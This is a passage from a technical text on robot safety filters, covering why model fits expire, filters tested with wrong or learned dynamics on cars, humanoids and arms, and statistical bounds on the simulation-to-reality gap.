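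This is good evidence for measuring first when the unknowns are identifiable, and the researchers limit their conclusion to that case. The program had to find only two numbers, mass and length, and it used exactly the same equations as the hidden pendulum. Real robots also have backlash, delay and contact errors, which no choice of mass and length can correct. The researchers expect randomisation to be more useful there.

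For a filter, the error in the estimated parameters matters more than the returns. The distance between the estimated and true parameters started at 1.12 and was still 0.64 after 50 runs, although the return had levelled off after ten. The error persisted partly because sensor noise entered the model's inputs as well as its targets, which biases the fit in a way that more data don't correct. The policy worked well even though the model's parameters were still badly wrong, so an engineer who stopped measuring when the return stopped improving could put those parameters into the filter's safety condition.

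### Why a fit expires

A fit describes the robot on the day of the recording, and the robot can change afterwards, most obviously in its payload. The delivery cart in the earlier example needed 2 metres to stop when loaded and 1.17 metres when empty. A filter fitted to the empty cart would use the shorter distance even when the cart is loaded.

Battery voltage changes within a single shift. Minitaur's battery ranged from 16.8 volts when full to 14 volts. By the motor formula, this drop reduces a stationary motor's maximum torque by 17 per cent. The loss is larger when the motor is already turning in the direction it has to push, because its rotation produces an opposing voltage. If that voltage is 8.4 volts, the voltage left to drive the motor falls from 8.4 to 5.6 volts, and the motor loses a third of its torque. A robot that can swing a leg forward quickly enough to catch itself on a full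 battery may therefore fall later in the shift. The voltage also depends on the battery's load, temperature and age, as Aljalbout and colleagues point out, so a single reading at rest isn't enough to predict it.

Temperature and wear act more slowly. Bjelonic and colleagues list both among the limits of their method, which assumes that temperature has little effect during the recording. Wear can change a joint's stiffness and backlash. *Sim-to-Real* allows for motors up to 20 per cent weaker or stronger than modelled.

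A software change can also invalidate a fit. The compensation software in Bjelonic and colleagues' motor made it behave as if it had an extra 0.0081 kilogram square metres of inertia, about half the inertia of the bare motor. A firmware update that switched off this compensation would change the robot's dynamics.

A policy can keep working on a robot that no longer matches the model used to train it. Hwangbo and colleagues used the same policies on ANYmal for more than three months, and the policies kept working after modifications added about 2 kilograms and a drive was replaced by one with a spring three times as stiff. The actuator network was trained on data from the softer springs, so its torque predictions for the new drive were presumably worse, and a filter that used them would have needed refitting.

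Floors change fastest. A robot can step from dry concrete onto a wet patch, and no earlier recording of its joints would help.

### Adapting while the robot runs

Online adaptation updates the parameters during operation. The simplest version extends least squares. After each new measurement, the program compares the measured torque with the predicted one and moves the estimate to reduce the difference:

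$$\hat\varphi_k = \hat\varphi_{k-1} + K_k\big(\tau_k - Y_k\,\hat\varphi_{k-1}\big).$$

The gain $K_k$ determines how far the estimate moves. To follow changes, the program gives older measurements less weight, for example by multiplying their weight by 0.99 at every step. At 100 measurements a second, its memory is about one second.

Suppose the 50-kilogram cart picks up a 50-kilogram load. After one second of steady acceleration, the old data still account for about 37 per cent of the estimate, so the estimated mass is about 82 kilograms instead of 100. With brakes that supply 400 newtons, the filter would calculate a stopping distance of 1.63 metres from 4 metres per second, but the cart needs 2 metres. A shorter memory would correct the estimate sooner but make it noisier.

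If the cart coasts, its motion contains no information about its mass. A program that keeps discarding old data then has nothing informative to replace them with, and it becomes so sensitive that a little noise can cause a large error in the estimate. The filter can make this worse, because keeping the robot away from hard manoeuvres also prevents measurements of how it responds to them.

A filter therefore needs a range that contains the true value, as in Cohen and colleagues' method, and the range has to widen when informative data stop arriving. If the last good test found a braking force of 400 newtons, give or take 10, and heat and wear could change it by 1 newton a minute, the range after an hour is 330 to 470 newtons. The loaded cart's safe stopping distance from 4 metres per second then rises from 2.05 to 2.42 metres. Someone who knows the brakes has to provide the rate of 1 newton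 a minute, because the estimator can't determine it.

The safe set also depends on the estimate, which adds a term to the barrier condition:

$$\dot h = \nabla_x h\cdot \dot x + \frac{\partial h}{\partial\hat\varphi}\,\dot{\hat\varphi} .$$

The command controls the first term, but the estimator determines the second. Suppose the cart is 1.5 metres from a wall and moving at 4 metres per second, and the filter is using an estimated friction coefficient of 1.0. The margin $h$ is then 0.68 metres. If the wheels begin to slip and the estimate drops to 0.3, $h$ becomes −1.22 metres. The new estimate is correct, but it comes too late for any command to stop the cart before the wall.

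It is safer to start from the worst plausible value and relax it only when measurements justify it. The safe set then grows as the filter learns, as long as the robot doesn't get worse faster than the filter allows for. This approach works well for mass, because a cart's load usually stays the same between stops and can be measured with a firm push. It works much less well for friction, because even a perfect estimate of the friction under the wheels doesn't determine the friction a metre ahead, where the cart may have to brake.

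## Trials of safety filters with wrong or learned models

No estimate of mass or friction is perfect, so every filter uses a model that is somewhat wrong. Several research teams have tested how much this matters by running filters whose models differed from the machines they controlled. Most of these trials used a simulated machine, which let the researchers choose the size of the error. Trials on hardware also include errors that nobody thought to simulate, but researchers seldom know how large those errors are.

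### A racing car with the wrong equations

Vamsi and colleagues tested their racing-car filter entirely in simulation. The car had to get past obstacles on a track 50 metres long and 4 metres wide. The simulation limited the tyres' sideways force and the steering rate, and it included motor lag. A planner proposed the commands, and one of two filters checked them.

One filter was a conventional control barrier function with a kinematic model, in which the car goes where its wheels point without slipping. The other used a neural network fitted to the simulated car's behaviour. Each set-up ran on the same 200 track layouts, none of which the researchers had used for tuning. A run counted as unsafe if the car hit something or left the track.

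| Speed | Set-up | Unsafe | Reached the goal | Stalled or ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m/s | Planner alone | 1 | 172 | 27 |
| 3.5 m/s | Planner with kinematic filter | 58 | 122 | 20 |
| 3.5 m/s | Planner with learned filter | 0 | 166 | 34 |
| 4.0 m/s | Planner alone | 12 | 168 | 20 |
| 4.0 m/s | Planner with kinematic filter | 70 | 55 | 75 |
| 4.0 m/s | Planner with learned filter | 0 | 169 | 31 |

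The kinematic filter made the car much more dangerous than it was with no filter. With the filter, the car was unsafe in 29 per cent of runs at the lower speed and 35 per cent at the higher one. According to Vamsi and colleagues, the filter enforced safety for a car without tyre slip or motor lag, so it replaced workable commands with ones that the simulated car could not carry out as predicted.

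The learned filter had no unsafe runs in 200 with the planner, though this result is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 1.5 per cent. When a learned driving policy replaced the planner, the same filter had three unsafe runs at 3.5 metres per second and one at 4.0.

The learned filter also had a limit on cornering force and a barrier function trained on emergency manoeuvres, so its dynamics model may not account for the whole difference between the two filters' results. For each training state, the researchers simulated 22 manoeuvres, such as hard braking while steering left, and labelled the state safe only if at least one of them avoided a collision for 1.5 seconds. Of the states outside an obstacle, 2.6 per cent failed this test. The share was 0.3 per cent at speeds below 1 metre per second and 4.4 per cent above 4 metres per second, so a barrier that marks only the obstacles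 misses more unsafe states at higher speeds.

The barrier network initially classified 1.7 per cent of unsafe states near obstacles as safe. The researchers raised the threshold for "safe" until the network made no such errors on states held out of training. This is a good check on the barrier network, but it can't reveal errors in the dynamics network that produced the labels.

The trial also left out the main difficulty of sim-to-real transfer. The dynamics network learned from the same simulator that stood in for the real car, so the only model error came from how imperfectly the network reproduced the simulator. Its predictions of the car's position one second ahead were typically off by 8.5 centimetres.

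### Less grip than the model assumed

To create a mismatch, Vamsi and colleagues lowered the simulated car's friction coefficient without retraining the filter's networks, which had been trained for a coefficient of 1.0. They ran 16 layouts at 4.0 metres per second.

| True friction coefficient | Unsafe, planner alone | Unsafe, with filter | Reached the goal, planner alone | Reached the goal, with filter |
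|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 11 |

Here a filter with the wrong friction coefficient still prevented most of the accidents. The sample is small, and even the difference between seven accidents and one could be chance (p = 0.07), but both rows show fewer accidents with the filter.

The cornering limit may be one reason. The filter holds sideways acceleration to 80 per cent of what the tyres could supply at a friction coefficient of 1.0, or 7.8 metres per second squared. At 0.85 the tyres can still supply 8.3, so the filter's commands remain achievable. At 0.70 they can supply only 6.9, so the filter can command more than the tyres can deliver. Even then, the planner asked for more than 90 per cent of the available grip on only 4 to 5 per cent of steps in the ordinary runs. A filter with the wrong friction coefficient can therefore do well on a task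 that seldom needs all the grip, but fail in an emergency stop like the delivery cart's.

Vamsi and colleagues give a different reason, which is that the filter could relax its safety condition. With one obstacle, the filter's program is roughly

$$\min_{v,\;s\ge 0}\; \|v\|^2 + \rho\, s^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad p\cdot v + s \ge q ,$$

with the limits on steering and motor as further constraints. The filter works on the rate at which the command changes, and $v$ is its adjustment to that rate. The vector $p$ measures how strongly an adjustment affects the barrier condition, and $q$ is how much effect the condition requires. The slack $s$ makes up any shortfall, at a price set by $\rho$. Only the safety condition has slack. The steering and motor limits have none, because no calculation can make a motor stronger.

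This arrangement keeps the commands within the motors' physical limits. SABLAS, an earlier method that penalises exceeding those limits during training, stayed within them in only 53 per cent of 100 simulated runs on its own test problem. Vamsi and colleagues' filter stayed within them in every run, but reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 89 per cent for SABLAS.

Slack also guarantees that the program has a solution, even with a useless barrier function, so the fact that it had one at all 74,590 recorded steps is not evidence of safety. Whenever $s$ is above zero, the filter sends a command that fails its own safety condition. This happened on 0.16 per cent of steps with the correct friction, 1.4 per cent at 0.85 and 1.0 per cent at 0.70.

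An engineer could use slack as a warning that the model no longer fits, but not as a measure of danger. Slack was slightly rarer on the slipperiest track, where the planner on its own crashed most often. It can also stay at zero throughout an accident, as it would have when the delivery cart hit the box.

### Why the car steered into the wall

Vamsi and colleagues prove a bound on how far the learned filter's command can be from the command that the same filter would compute with the true dynamics, barrier function and nominal controller. The proof uses a simpler program with one safety condition, no slack and no motor limits. Its solution has a formula:

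$$v^* = \frac{\max(q,0)}{\|p\|^2}\;p .$$

The learned filter puts slightly wrong values of $p$ and $q$ into this formula. Let $\varepsilon_p$ and $\varepsilon_q$ be the largest errors in them, $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ the largest values they can take, and $\sigma$ the smallest size of $p$. After one control period $\Delta t$, the two commands differ by at most

$$\Delta t\left[\, E + \frac{\bar p\,\varepsilon_q + \bar q\,\varepsilon_p}{\sigma^2} + \frac{2\,\bar q\,\bar p^{2}\,\varepsilon_p}{\sigma^4} \,\right],$$

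where $E$ collects the errors that enter through the nominal controller. If all three networks were exact, the bound would be zero.

The important quantity is $\sigma$, the least effect that an adjustment can have on safety. Halving it makes the last term 16 times as large. The single-motor case, where the formula reduces to $v = q/p$, shows why. Suppose $q = 1$ and the filter's value of $p$ is off by at most 0.1. If the filter's value is 1, the right adjustment lies between 0.9 and 1.1. If the filter's value is 0.2, the right adjustment lies between 3.3 and 10. If the filter's value is 0.05, the true $p$ may be negative, and the filter may push in the wrong direction.

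At 6 metres per second, the front tyre reached the limit of its sideways force, the calculated effect of steering on the wall barrier changed sign, and the filter steered the car into the wall. The researchers think the filter would have to plan several steps ahead to avoid this, and they don't expect a more accurate barrier network to fix it. A likely explanation is that easing the steering briefly restores some of an overloaded tyre's grip, so a filter that looks only one step ahead keeps easing the steering, even with a perfect model.

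The theorem is less useful to an engineer than it seems, because it bounds the difference between two commands over one step, not the distance to the wall. It also requires the largest errors anywhere in the operating range, while the tests give typical ones, such as a median error of 8.4 per cent in the predicted effect of commands. Vamsi and colleagues don't claim that its constants hold for the program they ran, which has slack, motor limits and several obstacles.

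### A humanoid heavier than its model

A filter can also leave mass out of its model and treat the consequences as a disturbance. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots* does this for TOCABI, a humanoid 1.8 metres tall with 33 joints. The filter's whole dynamics model is

$$\dot q = v + d ,$$

which means that the joints move at the commanded velocities $v$, apart from an error $d$. A separate controller, which does contain the robot's masses, turns the filtered velocities into motor torques. If the robot is heavier than that controller assumes, the joints lag behind their commands and $d$ grows. To allow for this, the filter uses the input-to-state repair described earlier:

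$$\nabla h\cdot v \;\ge\; -kh + \frac{\|\nabla h\|^2}{\eta} .$$

When the robot is at rest, the condition holds only if $h$ is at least $\|\nabla h\|^2/(k\eta)$. The filter therefore keeps a safety distance that grows as $k$ or $\eta$ decreases.

In simulation, the researchers made every link 20 per cent heavier than in the controller's model. They commanded hand movements that passed through the robot's torso and sidesteps that brought its feet together. Without a filter, the hand went more than 5 centimetres into the torso and the feet overlapped by more than 3 centimetres. The filter prevented both collisions.

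In the trials on hand movements, an ordinary barrier filter, without the last term, still left about half of the collisions, whatever the value of $k$. A filter that worked on accelerations and used the robot's masses directly also left about half. The input-to-state filter left none with $\eta = 10$ and $k$ up to 30 per second. Some collisions returned at larger values of $\eta$. Some also returned when $k$ was 35 or more, because the commands became jittery near the boundary. All these runs used the heavier links, and joints lag somewhat even when the masses are right, so the runs don't show how many of the collisions came from the wrong mass.

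The real TOCABI weighed 102 kilograms, while its model weighed 96. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset steered the robot's hand towards a box on a table, and the filter represented the hand and the box as spheres. The spheres stayed apart in all four approaches with $\eta = 30$, but overlapped by up to 8 centimetres in all three with $\eta = 50$. The box's sphere was a few centimetres larger than the box, so an overlap did not necessarily mean contact. By the formula above, raising $\eta$ from 30 to 50 cuts the reserve distance by 40 per cent if $k$ stays the same.

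Choosing a setting from the theorem requires a bound on $d$. The researchers had none, so they found a working setting by trial. They advise starting with small values of $k$ and $\eta$ and raising them until the robot performs its task adequately. That is reasonable for a robot whose weight stays the same, but if TOCABI later picked up a heavy load, $d$ would grow and the setting might no longer be safe.

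The filter also protects only against dangers written into $h$, which here are collisions, joint limits and overreaching. Balance depends instead on the torque controller. In a one-legged balancing test, the robot fell when the researchers switched off that controller's calculated torques, and they warn that it may also fall on uneven ground or when friction is uncertain.

### Learning the error from a real robot

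Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, measured the error on hardware instead of tuning against it. Their robot was a Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.32 metres tall that weighs about 40 kilograms. An existing policy handles the walking and takes a velocity command, and the filter changes only that command. Its dynamics model is

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \Delta t\,(u_k + d_k) ,$$

where $x$ is the robot's position and heading on the floor, $u$ the commanded velocity and $d$ the difference between the velocity the robot receives as a command and the one it achieves.

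They recorded about six minutes of obstacle-free walking with each of two controllers, the manufacturer's and one they had trained in simulation. They then trained a residual model for each controller on these recordings. Each model uses a network that generates many plausible values of $d$, so it also describes how much $d$ varies. The network takes the last four states and commands as input, which lets it detect delays.

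On the robot, the average of these values first corrects the command. If the robot tends to drift left at 0.1 metres per second, for instance, the correction adds 0.1 to the right. The filter then adjusts the command again, if necessary, to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,h(x_{k+1}) \mid \text{history}\,\big] \;\ge\; \alpha\, h(x_k) ,$$

in which $\alpha$ is now a fixed number between 0 and 1, and values closer to 1 are more cautious. The safety value may shrink at each step, but on average only to a fraction $\alpha$ of what it was.

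Computing this average exactly would take too long on the robot. Yang and colleagues use a function $h$ that curves downwards, for which

$$\mathbb{E}[h(x)] \;\ge\; h\big(\mathbb{E}[x]\big) - \frac{c}{2}\; n^\top \Sigma\, n .$$

Here $c$ bounds the curvature, $n$ is the direction between the obstacle and the robot, and $\Sigma$ describes the spread of the predicted position. The filter checks the average predicted position and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty along $n$, but not for uncertainty about sideways movement.

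A condition on the average does not by itself prevent collisions. A step that leaves $h$ at 1.2 nine times in ten and at −0.8 the tenth time has an average of 1.0. To limit such cases, Yang and colleagues use a result called Freedman's inequality. It needs two more numbers: $\sigma^2$, a bound on the variance of $h$ after one step, and $\delta$, a bound on how far $h$ can fall below its expected value in one step. With $m = \alpha^K h(x_0)$, the probability of leaving the safe set within $K$ steps is at most

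$$e^{m/\delta}\left( \frac{\sigma^2K}{m\delta+\sigma^2K} \right)^{(m\delta+\sigma^2K)/\delta^2} .$$

The user chooses an acceptable probability, and the program solves for $\alpha$.

The bound is sensitive to $\sigma$. With $m = 1$, $K = 10$, $\delta = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, it is 4 per cent. If the true $\sigma$ is 0.2, it rises to 34 per cent.

Most of the bound's inputs come from the same recordings. The network learned the average and spread of $d$ from them, and Yang and colleagues set the variance bound to the largest value in their experimental data. Only $\delta$ has a separate source, the distance the robot covers in a footstep. If the recordings contain no slippery ramp, the average, the spread and the variance bound can all be wrong on such a ramp, and the calculated probability may not reflect the error. The training walks also had no obstacles, although the filter changes the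 robot's commands most near them.

The proof is also limited to a single obstacle, although the researchers found that the filter worked with several. The guarantee covers only $K$ steps, and they extend it by adding up the risks of successive intervals. In their simulations an interval lasted a tenth of a second, so an allowed risk of 1 per cent per interval would add up to 100 per cent after ten seconds.

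Those simulations used a simple moving point with random disturbances. Allowing more risk let the point travel farther and produced more violations, though the measured rate always stayed well below the target. This comparison makes the filter look somewhat safer than it is, because the target is the chance of any violation during an interval, but Yang and colleagues measured the share of time steps that were unsafe, which can't be larger and is usually smaller.

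A path planner planned routes for the real G1 robot past fixed obstacles. Without a filter, the robot made contact because it did not follow the planned path exactly. With a standard barrier filter and no residual model, it either hit the obstacle or, under more cautious settings, took almost twice as long. With the learned residual, it avoided contact without the long delay. Outdoors, an operator steered the robot directly at people, and the filter turned it away.

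These are real successes with a model that never had to match a simulator, but Yang and colleagues don't report the number of runs, so the results don't provide a failure rate. Neither humanoid team varied the floor's grip or the delay in a controlled way. The G1's residual model updated its prediction only every 1.2 seconds, during which a robot walking at half a metre per second covers 60 centimetres. If the grip changed between updates, the filter would keep using the old prediction.

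### Filters that learn from camera images

For some dangers, nobody can write down the state, let alone the dynamics. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) wanted to stop a robot arm from spilling sweets from an open bag. They used a world model, a learned dynamics model that works on camera images. One part of the model compresses each image into a list of numbers $z$, called the latent state, and another predicts the next latent state $z'$ from $z$ and the robot's action $a$.

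People labelled the images that showed a spill, and a network learned a score $\ell(z)$ that is negative for those images. The researchers then approximated a value function that satisfies

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{ \ell(z),\; \max_a V(z') \Big\} .$$

This is a reachability filter like those in the first section, but it uses the world model instead of equations. $V$ is negative once a spill has happened or become unavoidable, and the filter takes over from the nominal controller when the predicted $V$ falls too low.

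The model for the real arm learned from 1,300 recordings of that arm, including 150 in which sweets spilled. The filter was tested on a deliberately bad policy, trained to lift the bag by its closed end. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, and in three of those 4 only a single sweet fell out. The filter prevented most of the spills even though it had no formal guarantee and used an approximate value function. On a simulated task with wooden blocks, the improvement was smaller, from 36 per cent of runs with a fallen block to 20 per cent.

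The researchers then replayed one unsafe lift from the recordings each time, changing only the bag or the background. The filter still prevented the spill with bags of other colours or a black cloth on the table. It failed with both classic and peanut M&M's, which came in stiffer bags and had different weights. For the classic bag, the filter intervened before the spill but could not prevent it.

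Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image network treated the new bags much like the old ones, while the prediction network had learned only how a bag of Skittles moves. The sample is tiny, but the trial directly tested a filter on hardware with a changed payload and changed contact. It shows that a filter can pass every test of changed appearance and still fail when the weight changes. As with Alan and colleagues' truck, whose filter left out the behaviour of the brakes, a real machine became unsafe because of dynamics missing from the model.

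### Treating unfamiliar predictions as dangerous

A world model can make a wrong prediction without any sign of uncertainty. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy demonstrate this in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, using a simulated car and a model whose training data never showed the car entering one of the two forbidden areas. When the model predicted a drive into that area, the predicted car jumped to a safe place elsewhere on the map. A filter built on this model would rate the drive as safe.

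The predicted state alone often doesn't reveal such a mistake, because a network tends to turn unfamiliar inputs into familiar-looking predictions. In one simulated test, a filter that checked only whether the latent state looked familiar detected 56 per cent of the unsafe states. Checking the state and the action together raised this to 87 per cent.

Seo and colleagues' own method trains several networks to predict the next latent state, each with an average and a spread, and measures

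$$u = H\big(\text{all predictions pooled}\big) - \text{average of } H\big(\text{each prediction}\big) ,$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If every network predicts the same wide spread, the two terms are equal and $u$ is zero. The outcome is then random, but the networks have learned how random it is. If each network makes a narrow prediction in a different place, the pooled distribution is much wider than any single one and $u$ is large, which suggests too little data.

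They choose a threshold $\bar u$ from recordings kept out of training, so that only a small, chosen share of familiar trajectories exceeds it. Then they change the score that defines failure to

$$\tilde\ell = \min\big\{\, \ell(z),\; \kappa(\bar u - u) \,\big\} ,$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. A prediction that is too uncertain now counts as a failure, just as a spill does. Because the filter plans around this score, it also avoids states from which every action leads to failure or into unfamiliar territory.

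In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues ran each set-up from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Failed | Succeeded safely | Ran out of time | Actions the filter changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Nakamura and colleagues' filter | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| The same with uncertainty | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |

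The uncertainty measure halved the failures compared with no filter, but one run in five still failed. The researchers also used a real robot arm playing Jenga to replay 50 recorded movements that had brought the tower down. The new filter prevented more of these collapses than the old one.

The method depends heavily on its threshold. In the simulated car test, raising it by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states the filter recognised from 95 to 43 per cent. The statistical guarantee behind the threshold limits false alarms on familiar trajectories, but not the number of dangerous predictions that go unnoticed. Seo and colleagues add that a prediction can be wrong even in familiar conditions.

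A hidden change in weight is an especially hard case. If a heavy bag looks exactly like a light one, the networks receive the same input and disagree no more than usual. The uncertainty can rise only after the bag starts to move differently, and by then it may be too late to stop the spill.

More caution also reduces performance, as the table's last two columns show. Some of that loss comes from switching abruptly to a separate safety policy, which may prevent a spill by not lifting the bag at all. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) trained a smoother value function so that the filter could make small corrections instead. On a real arm, this raised the share of runs that finished the task safely from 38 to 80 per cent. The smoother function makes the filter interfere less with the task, but it doesn't make the underlying world model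 more accurate.

### A box of unknown weight

When engineers know which quantities are uncertain, they can check an action against many possible values of them before the robot performs it. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues, 2025) applies this to two simulated robot arms, one of which picks up a box and hands it to the other. The filter isn't given the box's mass or its friction against the grippers.

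Simulating the whole handover for every combination of mass and friction would take too long, so the filter first simulates it once with the most likely values, 0.25 kilograms and a friction coefficient of 0.5. It finds the moments when the grip is closest to slipping and the motors are closest to their limits. Then it recomputes only a single time step at each of those moments, on a grid of 48 masses by 48 friction coefficients. The 2,304 calculations are independent, so a computer can run them in parallel.

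The danger score for the grip is the friction force in use divided by the maximum the contact can supply. Suppose two fingers each press with 10 newtons and the friction coefficient is 0.5. Together they can supply up to 10 newtons of friction, and holding a 0.25-kilogram box at rest takes about 2.5, so the score is about 0.25. If the coefficient is really 0.2, the score rises to 0.61. If the coefficient is 0.5 but the box weighs 1.05 kilograms, holding it takes 10.3 newtons, so it slips.

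The filter averages this score over all the combinations, weighted by their probability, and accepts the action if the average is below a chosen tolerance. As in training with domain randomisation, an average can conceal a serious risk. If combinations with a total probability of nine-tenths score 0.25, and the rest score 1 because the box is dropped, the average is 0.33. With a tolerance of 0.4, the filter would accept a one-in-ten chance of dropping the box. Directly limiting the probability of slipping would be safer.

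Each recalculation in the shortcut covers a single step, starting from the position that the arms and box would reach with the most likely values. It therefore misses any sagging or slipping that a heavier box might have caused earlier in the lift. The method also assumes that the simulator is accurate in every other respect, so a contact solver that lets held objects creep would affect all 2,304 results alike.

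If the uncertainty is too large to approve the action, the robot can make a small, safe test movement to narrow the range of possible values. Raising the box slightly is enough to weigh it. But as with Cassie's feet, a grip that doesn't slip gives only a lower limit on friction, and the handover may need more friction than that.

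## Guarantees that put a number on the gap

The racing car's learned filter had no unsafe runs in 200, but a filter that fails once in 100 runs would match that record about 13 per cent of the time. Statistical methods can use test results to bound the failure rate, or the error of the dynamics model itself. Other methods derive a bound from simulation alone, but this requires an assumption about how much the simulator differs from reality.

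### Counting clean trials

Suppose a robot fails with probability $p$ in each trial, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ clean trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Physical AI* gives bounds of 13.9 per cent after 20 clean trials and 5.8 per cent after 50. After 200 the bound is 1.5 per cent, and one failure among the 200 would raise it to 2.35 per cent. To show that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 runs, an engineer would need about 30,000 clean runs.

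The formula requires the team to choose $n$ in advance. If they restart the count after every failure, they will eventually get 200 consecutive clean trials even if the robot fails 2 per cent of the time, after about 2,800 trials on average. Sequential tests account for early stopping. *Physical AI* cites one that compares two policies using up to 32 per cent fewer trials.

The trials also have to be independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial robot tasks, advises counting whole runs or correcting for dependence, because each job starts from the state the earlier jobs left. Ten runs of 20 jobs without a failure amount to 200 successful jobs, but they still allow a 26 per cent chance of a failure somewhere in the next run. Abuelsamen similarly argues that the number of objects matters more than the number of attempts when testing a claim that a robot hand can handle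 unfamiliar objects. By the same reasoning, 200 failure-free stops on one warehouse floor count as only one sample for a claim about warehouse floors in general.

Simulated trials can replace some of the real ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones to get a valid confidence interval for real performance. One way to do this is to run some tests both in simulation and on hardware, then use the average difference to correct the simulated results. Abuelsamen reports that this pairing saves up to a quarter of the hardware trials when real and simulated results are closely correlated, and none when the correlation is near zero.

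### Measuring the model's error

A failure count applies only to the robot, controller and filter that produced it. To set a filter's margin, an engineer needs a limit on the model error, which similar arithmetic can provide. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, give the real robot and the model the same starting state and command, and measure how far apart they end up. They repeat this for $N$ randomly drawn states and commands and keep the largest difference, $\Lambda_N$. For a new draw from the same distribution,

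$$\Pr\big(\text{error} \le \Lambda_N\big) \ge 1-\varepsilon \quad\text{with confidence}\quad 1-(1-\varepsilon)^N .$$

With $N = 200$ and $\varepsilon = 1.5$ per cent, the confidence is 95 per cent. This is the same result as for 200 trials without a failure, except that it bounds the probability that a new error exceeds the largest recorded one, rather than the probability of failure.

The researchers measured this gap for a four-legged robot and for the small wheeled robots of Georgia Tech's Robotarium. They described both with the same simple steering model, updated ten times a second. They added random disturbances of up to $\Lambda_N$ to the model, checked their controllers in simulation, and ran them on the hardware. The robots reached their goals and avoided obstacles without further tuning of the controllers.

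The limit covers only one step at a time. A one-minute run has 600 steps, and with $\varepsilon = 1.5$ per cent, up to nine of them on average could exceed the limit. Independent random disturbances also tend to cancel, whereas real errors may not. If $\Lambda_N$ is 1 centimetre, a robot that always drifts left by 1 centimetre per step is a metre off course after ten seconds, but random sideways errors of up to 1 centimetre typically add up to only about 6 centimetres. A filter with a worst-case margin doesn't rely on this cancellation.

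Conformal calibration is a more flexible version of the same idea. Marques and Berenson (2026), in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, describe the standard procedure. Engineers first fix the model, then record $n$ transitions that they did not use to train it. They calculate the prediction error $R_i$ for each transition and sort the errors. For an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, they choose

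$$\hat q = \text{the } \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil\text{-th smallest error}, \qquad \Pr\big(R_{n+1}\le \hat q\big)\ge 1-\alpha .$$

With 199 recorded errors and a miss rate of 5 per cent, $\hat q$ is the 190th smallest error. The proof requires the old and new errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 200 ranks, so it falls within the lowest 190 at least 95 per cent of the time. The method needs no equations for the real robot and no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. It works even for a poor model, although $\hat q$ is then large.

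However, the probability is an average over all situations. If a tenth of the road is icy and $\alpha$ is 10 per cent, the limit could hold on every dry stretch and fail on every icy one. Finite data can't guarantee coverage for each situation unless the predicted region is too large to be useful. As a compromise, Marques and Berenson group situations by the robot's speed, its command and what its camera sees, and calibrate each group separately. A planner can then avoid driving fast on ice, where motion is hard to predict. They tested the method on a simulated moving point. The method needs some calibration data from ice and assumes that ice is equally slippery everywhere.

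Other researchers calibrate over longer motions, which avoids adding up the risk of every step. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) bounds a learned model's error over a fixed period. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) measures how far the real system strays from a whole planned trajectory. It tightens the planner's constraints by that amount, so a plan that is safe in the model is also safe on the real system with a chosen probability. That probability applies to new planning problems drawn from the same distribution as the calibration problems.

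### Penalising disagreement between simulators

*SPiDR* trains a policy entirely in simulation and aims to keep its cost on the real robot within a budget $d$. The cost $C(\pi)$ is the expected sum of penalties for unsafe behaviour, with each step's penalty counting $\gamma$ times as much as the previous step's. If $C_\xi$ is the cost in a simulator with parameters $\xi$, the researchers prove that

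$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[C_\xi(\pi)\big] + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[W_\xi(x,u)\big] .$$

$L$ is an upper bound on how quickly the expected future cost changes with the state. $W_\xi$ is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, which is the smallest average distance the simulated outcomes must be moved to match the real ones. If both outcomes are certain, $W_\xi$ is the distance between them. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 99, so an error of 0.001 at every step can add about $0.1L$ to the cost.

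Nobody can calculate $W_\xi$ without data from the real robot. The researchers assume that it is finite, and prove that a policy is safe if it meets the budget after paying a penalty for the largest $W_\xi$ of any simulator. In practice they replace this unknown penalty with $\lambda\,v(x,u)$, where

$$v(x,u) = \sum_j \operatorname{Var}\big(x'_{1,j},\dots,x'_{n,j}\big) .$$

$v$ is the sum of the variances of the next state's components across $n$ randomised simulators, each run for one step from the same state and command. The policy learns to avoid situations in which the simulators' predictions differ. For a pole balanced on a cart, for example, they differ most when the pole is nearly upright and the cart pushes hard.

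A second theorem connects this disagreement to the real gap. With a chosen probability,

$$\max_\xi W_\xi \;\le\; C_1 v + C_2\,\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{C_3}{n}} + \frac{C_4}{n} .$$

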